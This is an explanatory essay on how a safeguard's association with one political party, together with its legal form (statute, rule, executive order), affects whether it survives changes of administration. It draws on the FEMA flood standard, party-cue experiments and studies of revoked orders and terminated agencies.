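# Political coding and the survival of safety safeguards across administrations

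## What does it mean for a safeguard to be politically coded, and what counts as survival?

A safeguard is a rule, test, standard or practice for preventing harm, such as an emission limit, a vaccine schedule, or the tests a company runs on an AI model before releasing it. Some safeguards become politically coded, meaning that the public or political leaders associate them with one party or political identity. In the United States, the presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each new administration began undoing some of its predecessor's policies. Whether coding makes a safeguard easier or harder to remove after such a change is an old question in environmental and health policy, but a recent one in AI policy because most federal AI safeguards date from 2023 or later.

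In 1977 President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, ordered federal agencies to avoid, where they could, building in areas with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding in any given year. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, wrote the order into its regulations in 1980, and no president changed the definition of a floodplain until 2015. That year Barack Obama added the Federal Flood Risk Management Standard, which requires builders using federal money to plan for higher water and a wider floodplain. FEMA's *Updates to Floodplain Management and Protection of Wetlands Regulations* (2024) lists the main ways to comply: project future floods with climate science, add two feet to the expected flood level (three for critical buildings such as hospitals), or plan for a flood with a 0.2 percent annual chance.

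Donald Trump revoked Obama's addition in August 2017. Joe Biden restored it in May 2021 as part of an order on climate-related financial risk. Trump revoked it again on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

By then, though, FEMA had put the presidential order's standard into a binding regulation, effective September 2024. Smart Cities Dive reported on an internal memo that directed FEMA staff to stop enforcing the standard while the agency worked on rescinding or amending it. In March 2025 FEMA (2025) announced that it had stopped. It added that its floodplain regulations "remain in effect", but that it would return to the old 1 percent floodplain for ordinary projects. Projects that had already passed environmental review under the higher standard would keep it unless the recipient asked for a change, which would require a new review. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy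 group that opposes the rollback, said in its statement *Trump Administration Rescinds Flood Rule that Saves Homes, Lives and Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) that FEMA had still not proposed to repeal the regulation as of July 2026.

Whether the flood standard survived depends on what counts as survival. *Legal survival* means the rule or order is still formally in force. *Working survival* means the body responsible for the safeguard still has the staff, money and independence to carry it out. *Survival in practice* means the people and firms concerned still follow the safeguard, whatever the law now requires. At FEMA, the regulation remained formally in force, but staff had instructions not to apply it, and a fire station approved in 2024 kept its higher floor unless the town asked to lower it.

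A safeguard can also be repealed with little change in practice. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a limit on water flow from multi-nozzle showerheads. Nobody sued, and Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) suggest in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that this may be because virtually all showerheads already met the limit. Working survival is harder to observe than the other two measures because it can fade without official notice. The political scientist Rachel Potter writes in Good Authority that this can happen when career officials leave, since the same people often have to write a rule and later dismantle it, and some become demoralized and quit.

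### What coding is not

Political coding is the association between a safeguard and a political side, so it can grow or fade while the safeguard stays the same. An elite cue, meaning a signal from a politician or party about which side supports or opposes something, can be enough to change it. A rough test is whether someone's view of a flood standard would change if they learned that the other party wrote it, with the price and the evidence held fixed. If it would, their view depends partly on coding.

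Much opposition to safeguards has nothing to do with party names, and some of it is disagreement about facts. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted the flood standard for housing in April 2024 and predicted that elevating buildings would save millions of dollars in flood insurance premiums. In July 2026, HUD proposed to repeal the rule and said that public input cast doubt on the prediction. Insurance data could in principle settle that dispute.

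People can also agree on the facts and disagree about costs. FEMA justified its retreat by saying it would speed up rebuilding and lower expenses for communities. *Trump Administration to Cut Common-Sense Flood Rule* (Udvardy, 2026) cites HUD's own estimate that the standard would avoid $65 million to $357 million in property damage and tenant displacement over 40 years. But developers pay up front, while the savings arrive over decades and go partly to other people, so someone can accept the estimate and still object to the cost. The debate over chemical safety involves a similar argument. The web page for EPA's *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule* describes a February 2026 proposal to loosen accident-prevention requirements as a way to reduce regulatory burden. AIHA (2026), an occupational-health association, reported that one option is to eliminate the independent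 audits that plants must commission after an accident.

A safeguard also isn't politically coded just because one party sponsored it. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed the 1977 flood order, and it stayed unchanged under Ronald Reagan and both George Bushes. When Trump's FEMA dropped the newer standard in 2025, it went back to the floodplain as defined in Carter's order.

Real disputes mix political coding with objections to the safeguard itself. Biden's order had treated the flood standard as a matter of climate risk, and Trump's 2025 order revoked Biden's along with many others. Revocation in bulk looks more like coding than a judgment about floor heights, but it isn't proof. FEMA cited cost and delay two months later, and a president who disliked the standard only for its cost could have signed the same order.

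### Who can undo a safeguard, and how fast

AzPHA (2026), Arizona's public health association, ranks statutes as the most durable federal policies, followed by regulations and then executive orders. Safeguards can also take the form of guidance or voluntary commitments. Guidance states how an agency reads or applies the law, but does not have the force of law. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires it to keep.

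| Form | Who can undo it | How | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president | A new law | Usually years, if at all |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress | A new rule with public comment and reasons, or a fast-track veto | Months to years; the veto can be quicker |
| Executive order | Any later president | A signature | A day |
| Guidance | The agency | A notice or memo | Days to weeks |
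| Voluntary commitment | The company | A new policy, or silence | Any time |

The flood standard took several of these forms at once. The executive order was gone within a day. The detailed instructions that FEMA (2024) had issued as a policy document lasted about nine weeks longer. The regulation still existed after eighteen months.

Presidents can reverse one another's executive orders almost indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

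Rules take longer both to make and to repeal. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the significant ones and publish a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. A repeal has to go through the same steps because it legally counts as a new rule. FEMA needed eleven months to get its flood rule from proposal to effect, and more than three years counting from Biden's order. HUD's attempt to reverse its rule has been no quicker. It sent a draft repeal to White House reviewers in July 2025, withdrew it, resubmitted it six months later and published the proposal in July 2026. The proposal would generally restore the regulations that stood before 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026).

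The agency must also give reasons, and judges review them. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court threw out the repeal of a rule requiring passive safety restraints in cars because the agency had not addressed the benefits of airbags or its earlier finding that such restraints saved lives. Under the usual standard, set in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the agency must explain the change and show that the new policy is lawful and supported by good reasons. It must believe the new policy is better, but it need not convince the court of that. It must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier factual findings, and it must consider whether people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

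Extensive supporting evidence gives a rule some protection. HUD's 2024 economic analysis was nearly 50 pages long. In September 2026, the National Housing Law Project (2026), a tenants' advocate that opposes the repeal, objected that HUD had neither addressed its own findings nor produced a new cost analysis. The repeal was still a proposal then, so no court had considered the objection, but similar objections have defeated repeals before.

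An administration in a hurry can bypass these requirements. The law lets agencies skip advance comment for "good cause", which courts have treated as an exception for emergencies. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to postpone deadlines for methane controls at oil and gas sites. Environmental groups sued, but the EPA issued a final version in December and the court declared the challenge to the first version moot. The Department of Energy repealed its showerhead rule one week after a presidential order, giving the order as its only reason. Hart-Curran and Kranz note that courts have rejected that reasoning elsewhere, as in December 2025, when a Massachusetts federal court struck down a pause on wind-energy permits that the president had directed. But a delay or repeal takes effect immediately, before a court rules on it. More simply, an agency can leave a rule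 in place and stop applying it, as FEMA did.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a shortcut for overturning a recent rule through a joint resolution, which the president must sign. For 60 legislative days after receiving the rule, the Senate can pass the resolution with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If a rule arrives with fewer than 60 such days left in the session, the period restarts in the next Congress, so an incoming president's allies can try to overturn rules issued late in the predecessor's term. Rules finished early enough in a term avoid this second review period. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, counts one use before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. Trump signed 38 of those 42 resolutions, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions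 in 2025* (2025).

In 2025 Congress also applied the Congressional Review Act to actions that agencies had not treated as rules, including land-management plans and the federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle standards. In applying it to the waivers, Congress overrode the advice of its own audit office and the Senate parliamentarian. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that this expanded use of the act is illegal and threatens agency actions once thought settled.

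A veto does more lasting damage than an ordinary repeal, because the agency may not later issue a rule in "substantially the same form". The scope of that ban is unclear. In August 2025 a federal appeals court compared an entire vetoed privacy rule with a later, narrower rule on data breaches, and found them different enough even though the vetoed rule had also covered breaches. The case was still unsettled in early 2026, but if that reading holds, a safeguard vetoed as part of a large package could be reissued on its own.

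### Two predictions and a problem of inference

If Philip Wallach is right, these shortcuts matter more now than they would have fifty years ago. In Brookings' *The pendulum is the pits*, an essay from just before Biden took office, Wallach argues that regulation has become much more partisan and now relies on unilateral executive action. Regulation kept expanding under both Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, and deregulation of airlines and trucking began under Carter and continued under Reagan. People assumed that lasting change would come slowly, through Congress, as it did with the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which followed nearly a decade of proposals. Now each party expects the other to block or undo whatever it does, so presidents use orders, guidance and rules, as Obama did with the Clean Power Plan for power-station emissions. Wallach relies on examples rather than a count,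 and the union-notice orders show that some partisan reversals are decades old, but the link between partisanship and weak legal forms is still plausible.

Political coding could make a safeguard either less or more likely to survive. It may make the safeguard an early target for removal, because removing it pleases the incoming party's supporters whatever the safeguard actually does. Alternatively, coding may attract defenders. Politicians and advocacy groups who would have ignored a dull technical standard may sue over it, file comments, and restore it when their side returns to power.

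The flood standard is consistent with both predictions. Trump revoked it twice, and Biden reinstated it in between, in a stronger legal form. It would have counted as dead in 2018 but alive in late 2024, so the date of the count matters a good deal. Both predictions could also be right about different kinds of survival, because defenders who win in court can keep a rule's text in force while the agency that should apply it does nothing.

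The predictions are hard to tell apart mainly because coded safeguards also differ from uncoded ones in other ways, especially cost, age and legal form. For example, Obama's addition to Carter's order was revoked at the first change of party, while the original order survived its first change. But the addition was also stricter, and so more expensive to build to, and in August 2017 it was two and a half years old while Carter's order was forty. Both were executive orders, but usually the legal form differs too.

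If Wallach's Brookings essay is right, partisanship is one reason safeguards are issued as orders and guidance. A study that compares only safeguards of the same legal form would therefore miss part of the harm that political coding does. But researchers who ignore legal form would blame coding for the loss of safeguards that fell because one signature could remove them. The best evidence would come from a safeguard whose coding changed while its cost and legal form did not.

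## How does a technical safeguard come to belong to one party?

American environmental law began with very little political coding. In 1970 the Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act without a single vote against them, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed them. When Congress expanded the act in 1990, the House voted 401 to 25 in favor, and Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, cosponsored the bill. In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, carried a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) recounts this history and cites a Gallup survey from the following weeks, in which 89 percent of Democrats but only 37 percent of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetime.

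Researchers have several explanations for a change like this. People may copy their own party's leaders or recoil from the other party's. They may dislike the proposed remedy, whoever proposes it. Or the businesses that would have to pay for a safeguard may organize against it and win a party's support. These can all be true at once, but how long the political coding lasts may depend on which one dominates. Coding that comes from leaders could fade if the leaders changed their minds, while dislike of a remedy would probably last as long as the remedy did.

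### Following one's own party

The best-known experiments on party cues concern welfare. Geoffrey Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), gave 79 students with strong political views a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a plan more generous than any real one, which paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and added food stamps, medical insurance and college tuition. Others read about a plan harsher than any real one, which paid $250 a month and had a lifetime limit of 18 months. Half the students also read that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

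The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if Democrats did. The content of the plan did not significantly affect how the two groups differed.

In a second experiment, 54 liberal students judged the plans by their content when there were no party labels, preferring the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31. When the harsh plan was attributed to Democrats and the generous one to Republicans, they preferred the harsh plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Conservatives reversed their preference in the same way in a third experiment, which presented both plans side by side. Students who saw party labels remembered about as many details as those who didn't, so they were still reading the plans. A fourth experiment indicated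 that the party's position changed what people assumed the plan would do and which moral values they saw in it.

Few participants noticed their party's influence on their views. In the first experiment, students rated the influence of "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" at 3.25 out of 7, compared with 5.71 for the details of the proposal. So asking people why they oppose a safeguard is a poor way to find out whether it is politically coded.

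Cohen chose students for their partisanship and showed them two almost unanimous parties, and both choices probably enlarged the effect. More recent work finds a weaker effect. Poli Sci Data's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 study, reports that most people barely changed their policy views when Rasmus Skytte tested party cues as they appear in actual news coverage. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that people rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy. Urging people to think harder made no measurable difference. The finding about information is hard to reconcile with Cohen's results, since his students had plenty of information and still followed their party. Perhaps ordinary voters are less partisan than the students were.

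Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American adults discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers set the chatbot's party and its opinion separately, so that a Republican might hear a fellow "Republican" disagree, or a "Democrat" agree. Some of these conversations improved feelings toward the other party, but they didn't measurably change people's own positions, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later. These results may not apply to cues from politicians on technical rules, because the participants talked to a chatbot about issues they already cared about. Cohen expected cues to work best where a policy's merits are ambiguous and its moral meaning isn't yet fixed, which describes a formula for calculating floodplains much better than it describes abortion.

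### Recoiling from the other party

In Cohen's first experiment, whenever one party supported the plan, the other opposed it, so the results can't separate loyalty to one's own party from dislike of the other. Flores, Cole and colleagues, in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022), asked 12,955 people in seven countries to rate plans for managing the pandemic. They used a wider range of sponsors, attributing the same plans to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts.

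| Who proposed the plan | Average support (seven-point scale centered on zero) |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the respondent's own side | 1.00 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| A bipartisan coalition | 0.93 |
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |

A proposal from one's own side did no better than one from experts, but a proposal from the other side lost about a third of a point. This suggests that most of the harm comes from attaching the rival's name to a proposal. Respondents also disliked the other side's politicians much more than they liked their own, which fits this reading.

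A third of a point is small compared with the gaps of more than two points in Cohen's first experiment. The plan's content also mattered more than its sponsor. A plan that emphasized public health averaged 1.26, while one that emphasized the economy averaged 0.49. The split between liberals and conservatives in the United States was not unusual. It was larger than average in Sweden and Italy, and close to zero in Britain.

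Expert sponsorship helps only if people keep seeing experts as neutral, but experts have political views too. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* that ideology predicted beliefs about treatments even among critical-care physicians. The differences were related to the physicians' preferred cable news, not to how much scientific research they had seen.

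Experiments like these show that a rival's endorsement can put people off. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined whether this had happened on a national scale with climate change. They argue that Republicans became more skeptical of climate science largely in reaction to Democratic leaders who championed it.

Merkley and Stecula measured skepticism over time by combining nearly 200 opinion polls into two series, one quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and one annual from 1986 to 2014. They then used automated analysis of news coverage to build matching series for possible causes, including messages from each party's leaders. Skepticism rose and fell with party cues, especially those from Democrats, both among Republicans and in the public as a whole. Merkley and Stecula argue that the Democratic messages came first and the Republican backlash followed. They also ran a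 survey experiment with 3,000 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether party cues could cause such a change.

If they are right, a prominent Democrat who speaks up for a safeguard may gain it attention and supporters but also lead Republicans to see it as a Democratic cause.

The design leaves room for other explanations, though. The quarterly series has at most 56 data points and the annual one 29, and a lot happened in those years. Democratic leaders probably talked most about climate when a treaty or bill was pending, which is also when opponents had most reason to campaign against it. The campaign, rather than the speeches, could then have caused Republican skepticism. Showing that the speeches came before the skepticism doesn't rule this out, because something earlier could have caused both. The news analysis also depends on which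 outlets it includes. If many Republicans took their cues from talk radio, an analysis of newspapers and television would make Democratic leaders look more influential than they were.

The survey experiment avoids these problems, but it can only show that a cue shifts the views of people who have just read it, at a time when climate was already a party issue. That doesn't establish that such cues created the divide. And both parts of the study measure belief in climate science rather than support for a particular emission limit.

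There is better evidence that political leaders mattered in some way. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. Exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. That is hard to explain if conservatism by itself leads people to reject climate science.

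Evolution is an imperfect comparison with climate change, because it touches religious belief directly and accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a tax or an emission limit. But Tesler also ran a national survey experiment. It suggested that Americans would doubt man-made warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would make no such difference.

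Tesler's experiment gives Republican leaders a large role, while Merkley and Stecula emphasize Democratic ones. The two accounts are compatible, since Republicans could have become wary because of what Democrats said and stayed wary because their own leaders shared their wariness. Tesler's result is more hopeful for safeguards, because it implies that a party's own leaders could undo some of the coding.

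### Disliking the remedy

People sometimes reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this idea in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. Campbell told Duke Today that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014). In one study, Republicans and Democrats read a statement about global warming along with a proposed solution. When the solution was taxation or government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that the world would warm as much as climate scientists expected, compared with 55 percent when it was new technology promoted through the free market, IFLScience reported. The fourth study found a similar tendency in how liberals who support gun control viewed crime.

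Campbell told VICE News that the effect comes from personal ideology and has nothing to do with belonging to a group. If that is right, solution aversion is not political coding in the strict sense, because the same person would object to the rule whichever party wrote it. But people who dislike regulation mostly vote Republican, so most of a regulation's opponents can be in one party before any politician has mentioned it. Politicians who notice this may then send cues of their own.

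By 2014, however, regulating emissions was a recognizably Democratic idea, and the Republicans in the experiment may have reacted to that as well as to the regulation itself. Having Republican leaders propose the regulation would help test this. Cohen did something similar with welfare. Conservatives rated the lavish plan 6.13 out of 7 when Republicans supported it, higher than the 4.86 they gave the harsh plan with the same support. The groups were small and the study tested welfare rather than climate policy, but the result suggests that people's dislike of a remedy can give way when their own party supports it.

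A cue doesn't have to mention a party. In *Political Ideology Affects Energy-Efficiency Attitudes and Choices* (2013), Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick surveyed 657 American adults and found that conservatives were less keen on investing in energy efficiency, mainly because they put less value on cutting carbon emissions. Saving money and relying less on foreign oil appealed more widely.

The Fuqua School of Business' *Environmental Labels May Discourage Conservatives from Buying Energy-Efficient Products* describes an experiment in which 210 people each got $2 to spend on a light bulb and kept the change. Everyone learned that a compact fluorescent bulb lasts 9,000 hours longer than an incandescent one and cuts energy costs by 75 percent. When the fluorescent bulb cost $1.50 and the incandescent one 50 cents, liberals and conservatives chose the fluorescent bulb about equally often if its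 sticker was blank. If the sticker said "Protect The Environment", moderates and conservatives were less likely to buy it. When both bulbs cost 50 cents, all but one person bought the fluorescent bulb, whatever the sticker said.

This is close to a direct test of coding, because only the label changed while the price and the evidence stayed the same. Participants also spent real money. But dividing 210 people by price, sticker and ideology left small groups, and there has been little direct replication. A later paper, *Which Consumers Change Their Food Choices in Response to Carbon Footprint Labels*, identified only this light bulb study as a real-choice experiment on ideology and environmental labels.

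Results from related studies differ. *Planet or pocketbook* (Forster, Kunreuther and Weber, 2021) asked homeowners about energy upgrades such as insulation. Mentioning climate benefits alongside the financial ones made liberals more interested and had no effect on conservatives. *Norms, prices, and commitment*, an overview of field experiments on energy use, cites one experiment in which liberals responded more strongly than conservatives to energy-saving norms and another in which ideology made no difference. Overall, there is stronger evidence that environmental messages fail to win conservatives over than that they drive conservatives away.

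If the light-bulb result holds, a safeguard can become politically coded through whatever people associate it with. The sticker linked an ordinary bulb to a cause already associated with one political side. Something similar may have happened to the federal flood standard when Biden restored it as part of an order on climate-related financial risk, although two extra feet of height protect against flooding regardless of its cause. Differences in how the vaccines were introduced may also help explain why HPV vaccines caused more political conflict in the United States than hepatitis B vaccines.

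### From divided voters to repeal

When the public is divided over a safeguard, officials still decide whether to repeal it, and it isn't obvious that they are following the voters. Hardly anyone can have had an opinion about the flood standard when Trump first revoked it in 2017.

*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes parties as coalitions of organized groups, such as businesses and activists, that each want particular policies. It suggests that officials follow these groups, which have the most influence when a party nominates its candidates. The party then tries to please voters only as far as it must to win elections, which may not be very far, because most voters know little about policy. On this theory, an industry that objects to a safeguard needs to help nominate people who share its objection, rather than persuade the public. Voters will later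 take their cues from those people.

The history of environmental politics fits this fairly well. Guber cites research on the House of Representatives from the 1970s that found differences between the parties even after accounting for what members' constituents wanted. As early as 1974, the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale predicted that business would resist the cost of environmental protection and that the consensus would not last. Between 1990 and 1997, conservatives fought the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, by attacking its economic effects and the science behind it. Tesler found that attentive conservatives in that same decade trusted climate scientists more than liberals did.

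In 2002 political consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without unduly offending voters, which suggests that the candidates' voters were not demanding that opposition. By 2013 Democrats and Republicans in Congress were more than 70 points apart in their average scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

Public opinion still matters. The environmental laws of the 1970s passed during a surge of public concern, when opposing them looked risky for either party. Political coding lowers that risk. A Republican official who wants to drop a safeguard to help an industry has to worry about voter anger if Republican voters like the safeguard, but has much less to worry about if they see it as a Democratic project. Repeal may even please them. Coding can therefore strongly affect whether a safeguard survives, even when people first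 wanted to repeal it for other reasons.

A safeguard's legal form also affects how well voters can protect it. Hundreds of members of Congress have to vote publicly to repeal a popular statute, and each can lose their seat over it. A president can revoke an executive order alone, and has little to fear from voters in either party if few people have heard of the safeguard.

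## How often are inherited policies undone when power changes hands?

New presidents leave most of the executive orders they inherit in place. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive Action that Lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 orders that presidents issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents had revoked about 26 percent of them, excluding ceremonial orders such as those that create medals or close offices for holidays. On average, an order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term.

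An order was about 4.5 percentage points more likely to be undone in the next term if the next president came from the other party. That is a large increase on a base of 11 percent, but most orders still survived the first term of a president from the other party. An order was also about 3 points more likely to be undone if one party had controlled both the White House and Congress when the president signed it. The political scientist Sharece Thrower has suggested that this is because presidents who face a hostile Congress write more moderate orders, which their successors have less reason to undo.

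Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, analyzed revocations between 1937 and 2013 and concluded that an order's lifespan depends on its own features and on later political conditions. Lowande and Poznansky corrected some errors in her data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president, and got broadly similar results. But they also found that most of the political effects could appear positive, negative or negligible depending on which control variables were included. The effect that held up best was disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one now in office, one measure of which is whether they belonged to different parties.

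A count of revocations can also be a poor measure of how much policy changed. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed one order that revoked more than 360 others, about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House described the revoked orders as "obsolete or inactive". Reagan was promoting deregulation at the time, and the press reported the record number, but hardly any policy changed.

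Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) reports a lower figure, with successors reversing 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Harry Truman through Barack Obama, or 12 percent. The count seems to omit Reagan's mass revocation, since it lists no president with more than 64 reversals. The article also reports that party made almost no difference. Presidents reversed about 7.8 orders a year after a change of party and 7.1 when their own party had kept the White House.

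These raw averages don't rule out a party effect, because a president who succeeds an ally still inherits orders from earlier opponents. George H. W. Bush, for example, could revoke Jimmy Carter's orders as easily as Reagan could. Lowande and Poznansky followed each order into the next term, which is a better test of what happens when power changes hands.

### Orders that have already done their work

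A president who revokes a predecessor's order can't always undo its results. Lowande and Poznansky use the term *outcome immutability* for the degree to which a policy's results cannot practicably be undone. It is high for selling public land or releasing classified information, and very low for a rule that tells agencies how to review building permits, which has an effect only as long as someone keeps applying it.

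The researchers classed an order as immutable if it permanently gave up government property or staff, physically moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a specific purpose. About 41 percent of orders met this definition. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of the immutable orders, compared with 30 percent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for politics, subject matter and whether an order had appeared in the news.

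One clear case involves the surplus military weapons and vehicles that the Department of Defense has passed to local police since 1997. After photographs of heavily equipped officers in Ferguson, Missouri, caused an outcry in 2014, Obama signed an order that recalled tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some camouflage clothing. It also banned the transfer of .50 caliber weapons. Every police agency with recalled equipment gave it up within six months.

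Donald Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but much of its effect was permanent. Police didn't get the equipment back, because the Defense Department had usually scrapped it. The military had no use for most of it, and storage was expensive. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up old armored vehicles during target practice. The department also gave police no .50 caliber weapons, although the rules now allowed it, and the total amount of equipment in circulation did not rise.

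Inherited policies that are hard to undo can also frustrate a president who wants to add a safeguard. On his second day in office, Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison, which still held about 240 detainees, to be closed within a year. But the Bush administration had collected little evidence that could be used in court, and interrogators had obtained some of it by coercion, which made trials difficult. Obama never closed the prison, partly because of these difficulties and partly because of opposition in Congress and elsewhere.

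Few safeguards are as hard to reverse as destroying a grenade launcher. Most need continuous work, such as inspections, tests or permit reviews, and stop protecting people when it stops. The federal flood standard is somewhere in between, because buildings that already have higher floors will keep them but later buildings may not have them. Immutable orders have also become rarer. They were the majority of orders until the early 1950s and have been about one in five since Reagan.

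Immutable orders may be revoked less often because presidents see little point in revoking an order that has already had its effect, rather than because the orders are well defended. Presidents sometimes revoke such orders anyway, as Trump did with the equipment recall, because the announcement itself pleases supporters. Lowande and Poznansky expected a change of party to matter less for immutable orders. The estimates pointed that way, but the difference was too uncertain to establish.

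### Agencies and the yearly risk of closure

A safeguard also depends on the organization that carries it out. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) tracked 426 government agencies, starting in 1946, and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, although the article prints 62. Many political scientists had once believed that agencies almost never close. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but his sample missed any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis avoided this problem by following every agency in his sample from its creation.

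Lewis used a hazard model, a standard way to study how long things last. The hazard here is the chance that an agency that has survived so far will close in the coming year. The main analysis covers 251 closures in 6,477 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), so just under 4 percent of surviving agencies closed in an average year. The model estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the yearly risk when the others stay the same. It can also use data on agencies that were still open in 1997, even though their closing dates were not yet known.

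The arrival of an unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, raised an agency's yearly risk of closure by about 67 percent. Lewis's totals imply a risk of roughly 3 percent a year under a friendly president, which would make it 5 percent under an unfriendly one. Over a four-year term, about 11 of every 100 agencies would close under a friendly president and about 19 under an unfriendly one, so most would survive either way. This simplified calculation assumes that an agency's risk doesn't change with age.

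Legal origin mattered even more. The annual risk of closure was about half as high for agencies created by statute as for those created by executive action. Together, the two estimates imply that this risk was about a fifth lower for a statutory agency under an unfriendly president than for an executive-created agency under a friendly one.

An agency's risk of termination was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House, since a divided government is more likely to include someone willing to defend the agency. Agencies fared worst if they were created when one party controlled both and later faced full control by the other. These agencies were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

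An agency's closure doesn't always end its work. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis counted agencies as closed if they had lost their name, location and some of their functions, even if many of the staff kept working elsewhere. His figures therefore overstate how often the government stopped doing an agency's work. They also miss agencies that kept their name but lost most of their staff or independence, and those losses can harm a safeguard more than a transfer does.

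### Why Congress seldom repeals a law

Repealing a law is harder than passing one, even though the formal steps are the same. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* draws on *Congress in Reverse* (2020), which he wrote with Nate Birkhead. They classified 60 years of bills as new laws, amendments, reauthorizations, spending bills or repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber or become law, even after accounting for other differences between the bills.

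Repeal is difficult partly because it leaves little to negotiate. Supporters of a new law can adjust its content until enough members agree, or trade votes on one provision for votes on another. A repeal mostly offers a choice between keeping the law and going back to what came before. Some people will also have come to depend on the law and will fight to keep it, a process called policy feedback. Ragusa argues that the party that passed the law will resist repeal even if the law is defective, to protect its own reputation and to deny the other party a victory.

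Repeals succeed mostly when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long absence. Such a party has a backlog of laws it wants to remove and members willing to follow their leaders. Holding the White House and both chambers helps much less. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly.

They also found that the risk of repeal is highest in the first ten years after passage and then drops sharply. But although the average risk for older laws is low, it can be high under certain majorities. Ragusa's examples of landmark repeals come from the Republicans who won Congress in 1994 after decades in the minority. They ended the national speed limit, which was about 21 years old, and the Glass-Steagall banking rules and a federal welfare program, which were both more than 60 years old.

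Congress can amend a law without repealing it. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Laws passed under divided government, or when the House and Senate disagreed, were more likely to change later. Executive orders show the opposite pattern, with those issued under divided government lasting longer.

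The contrast may reflect what is being counted. Presidents who expect opposition can write modest orders that nobody bothers to revoke, whereas a law that needs votes from several factions may contain compromises that all of them want to revisit. An amendment can also strengthen a law. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that support from both parties will keep a safeguard intact.

Statutes may also look more durable than they are. Foster, in *Persistent unilateral action*, argues that groups with powerful backing can get a law through Congress, while weaker groups have to settle for an executive order. On his account, the weaker groups lose their policy under a hostile president because they were weak from the start. If so, statutes outlast executive orders partly because their backers are stronger. The same objection applies to Lewis's estimate for statutory agencies. Foster's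 mathematical model and case study make this explanation plausible but don't measure the size of the effect, and he accepts that legislation may be harder to reverse in its own right.

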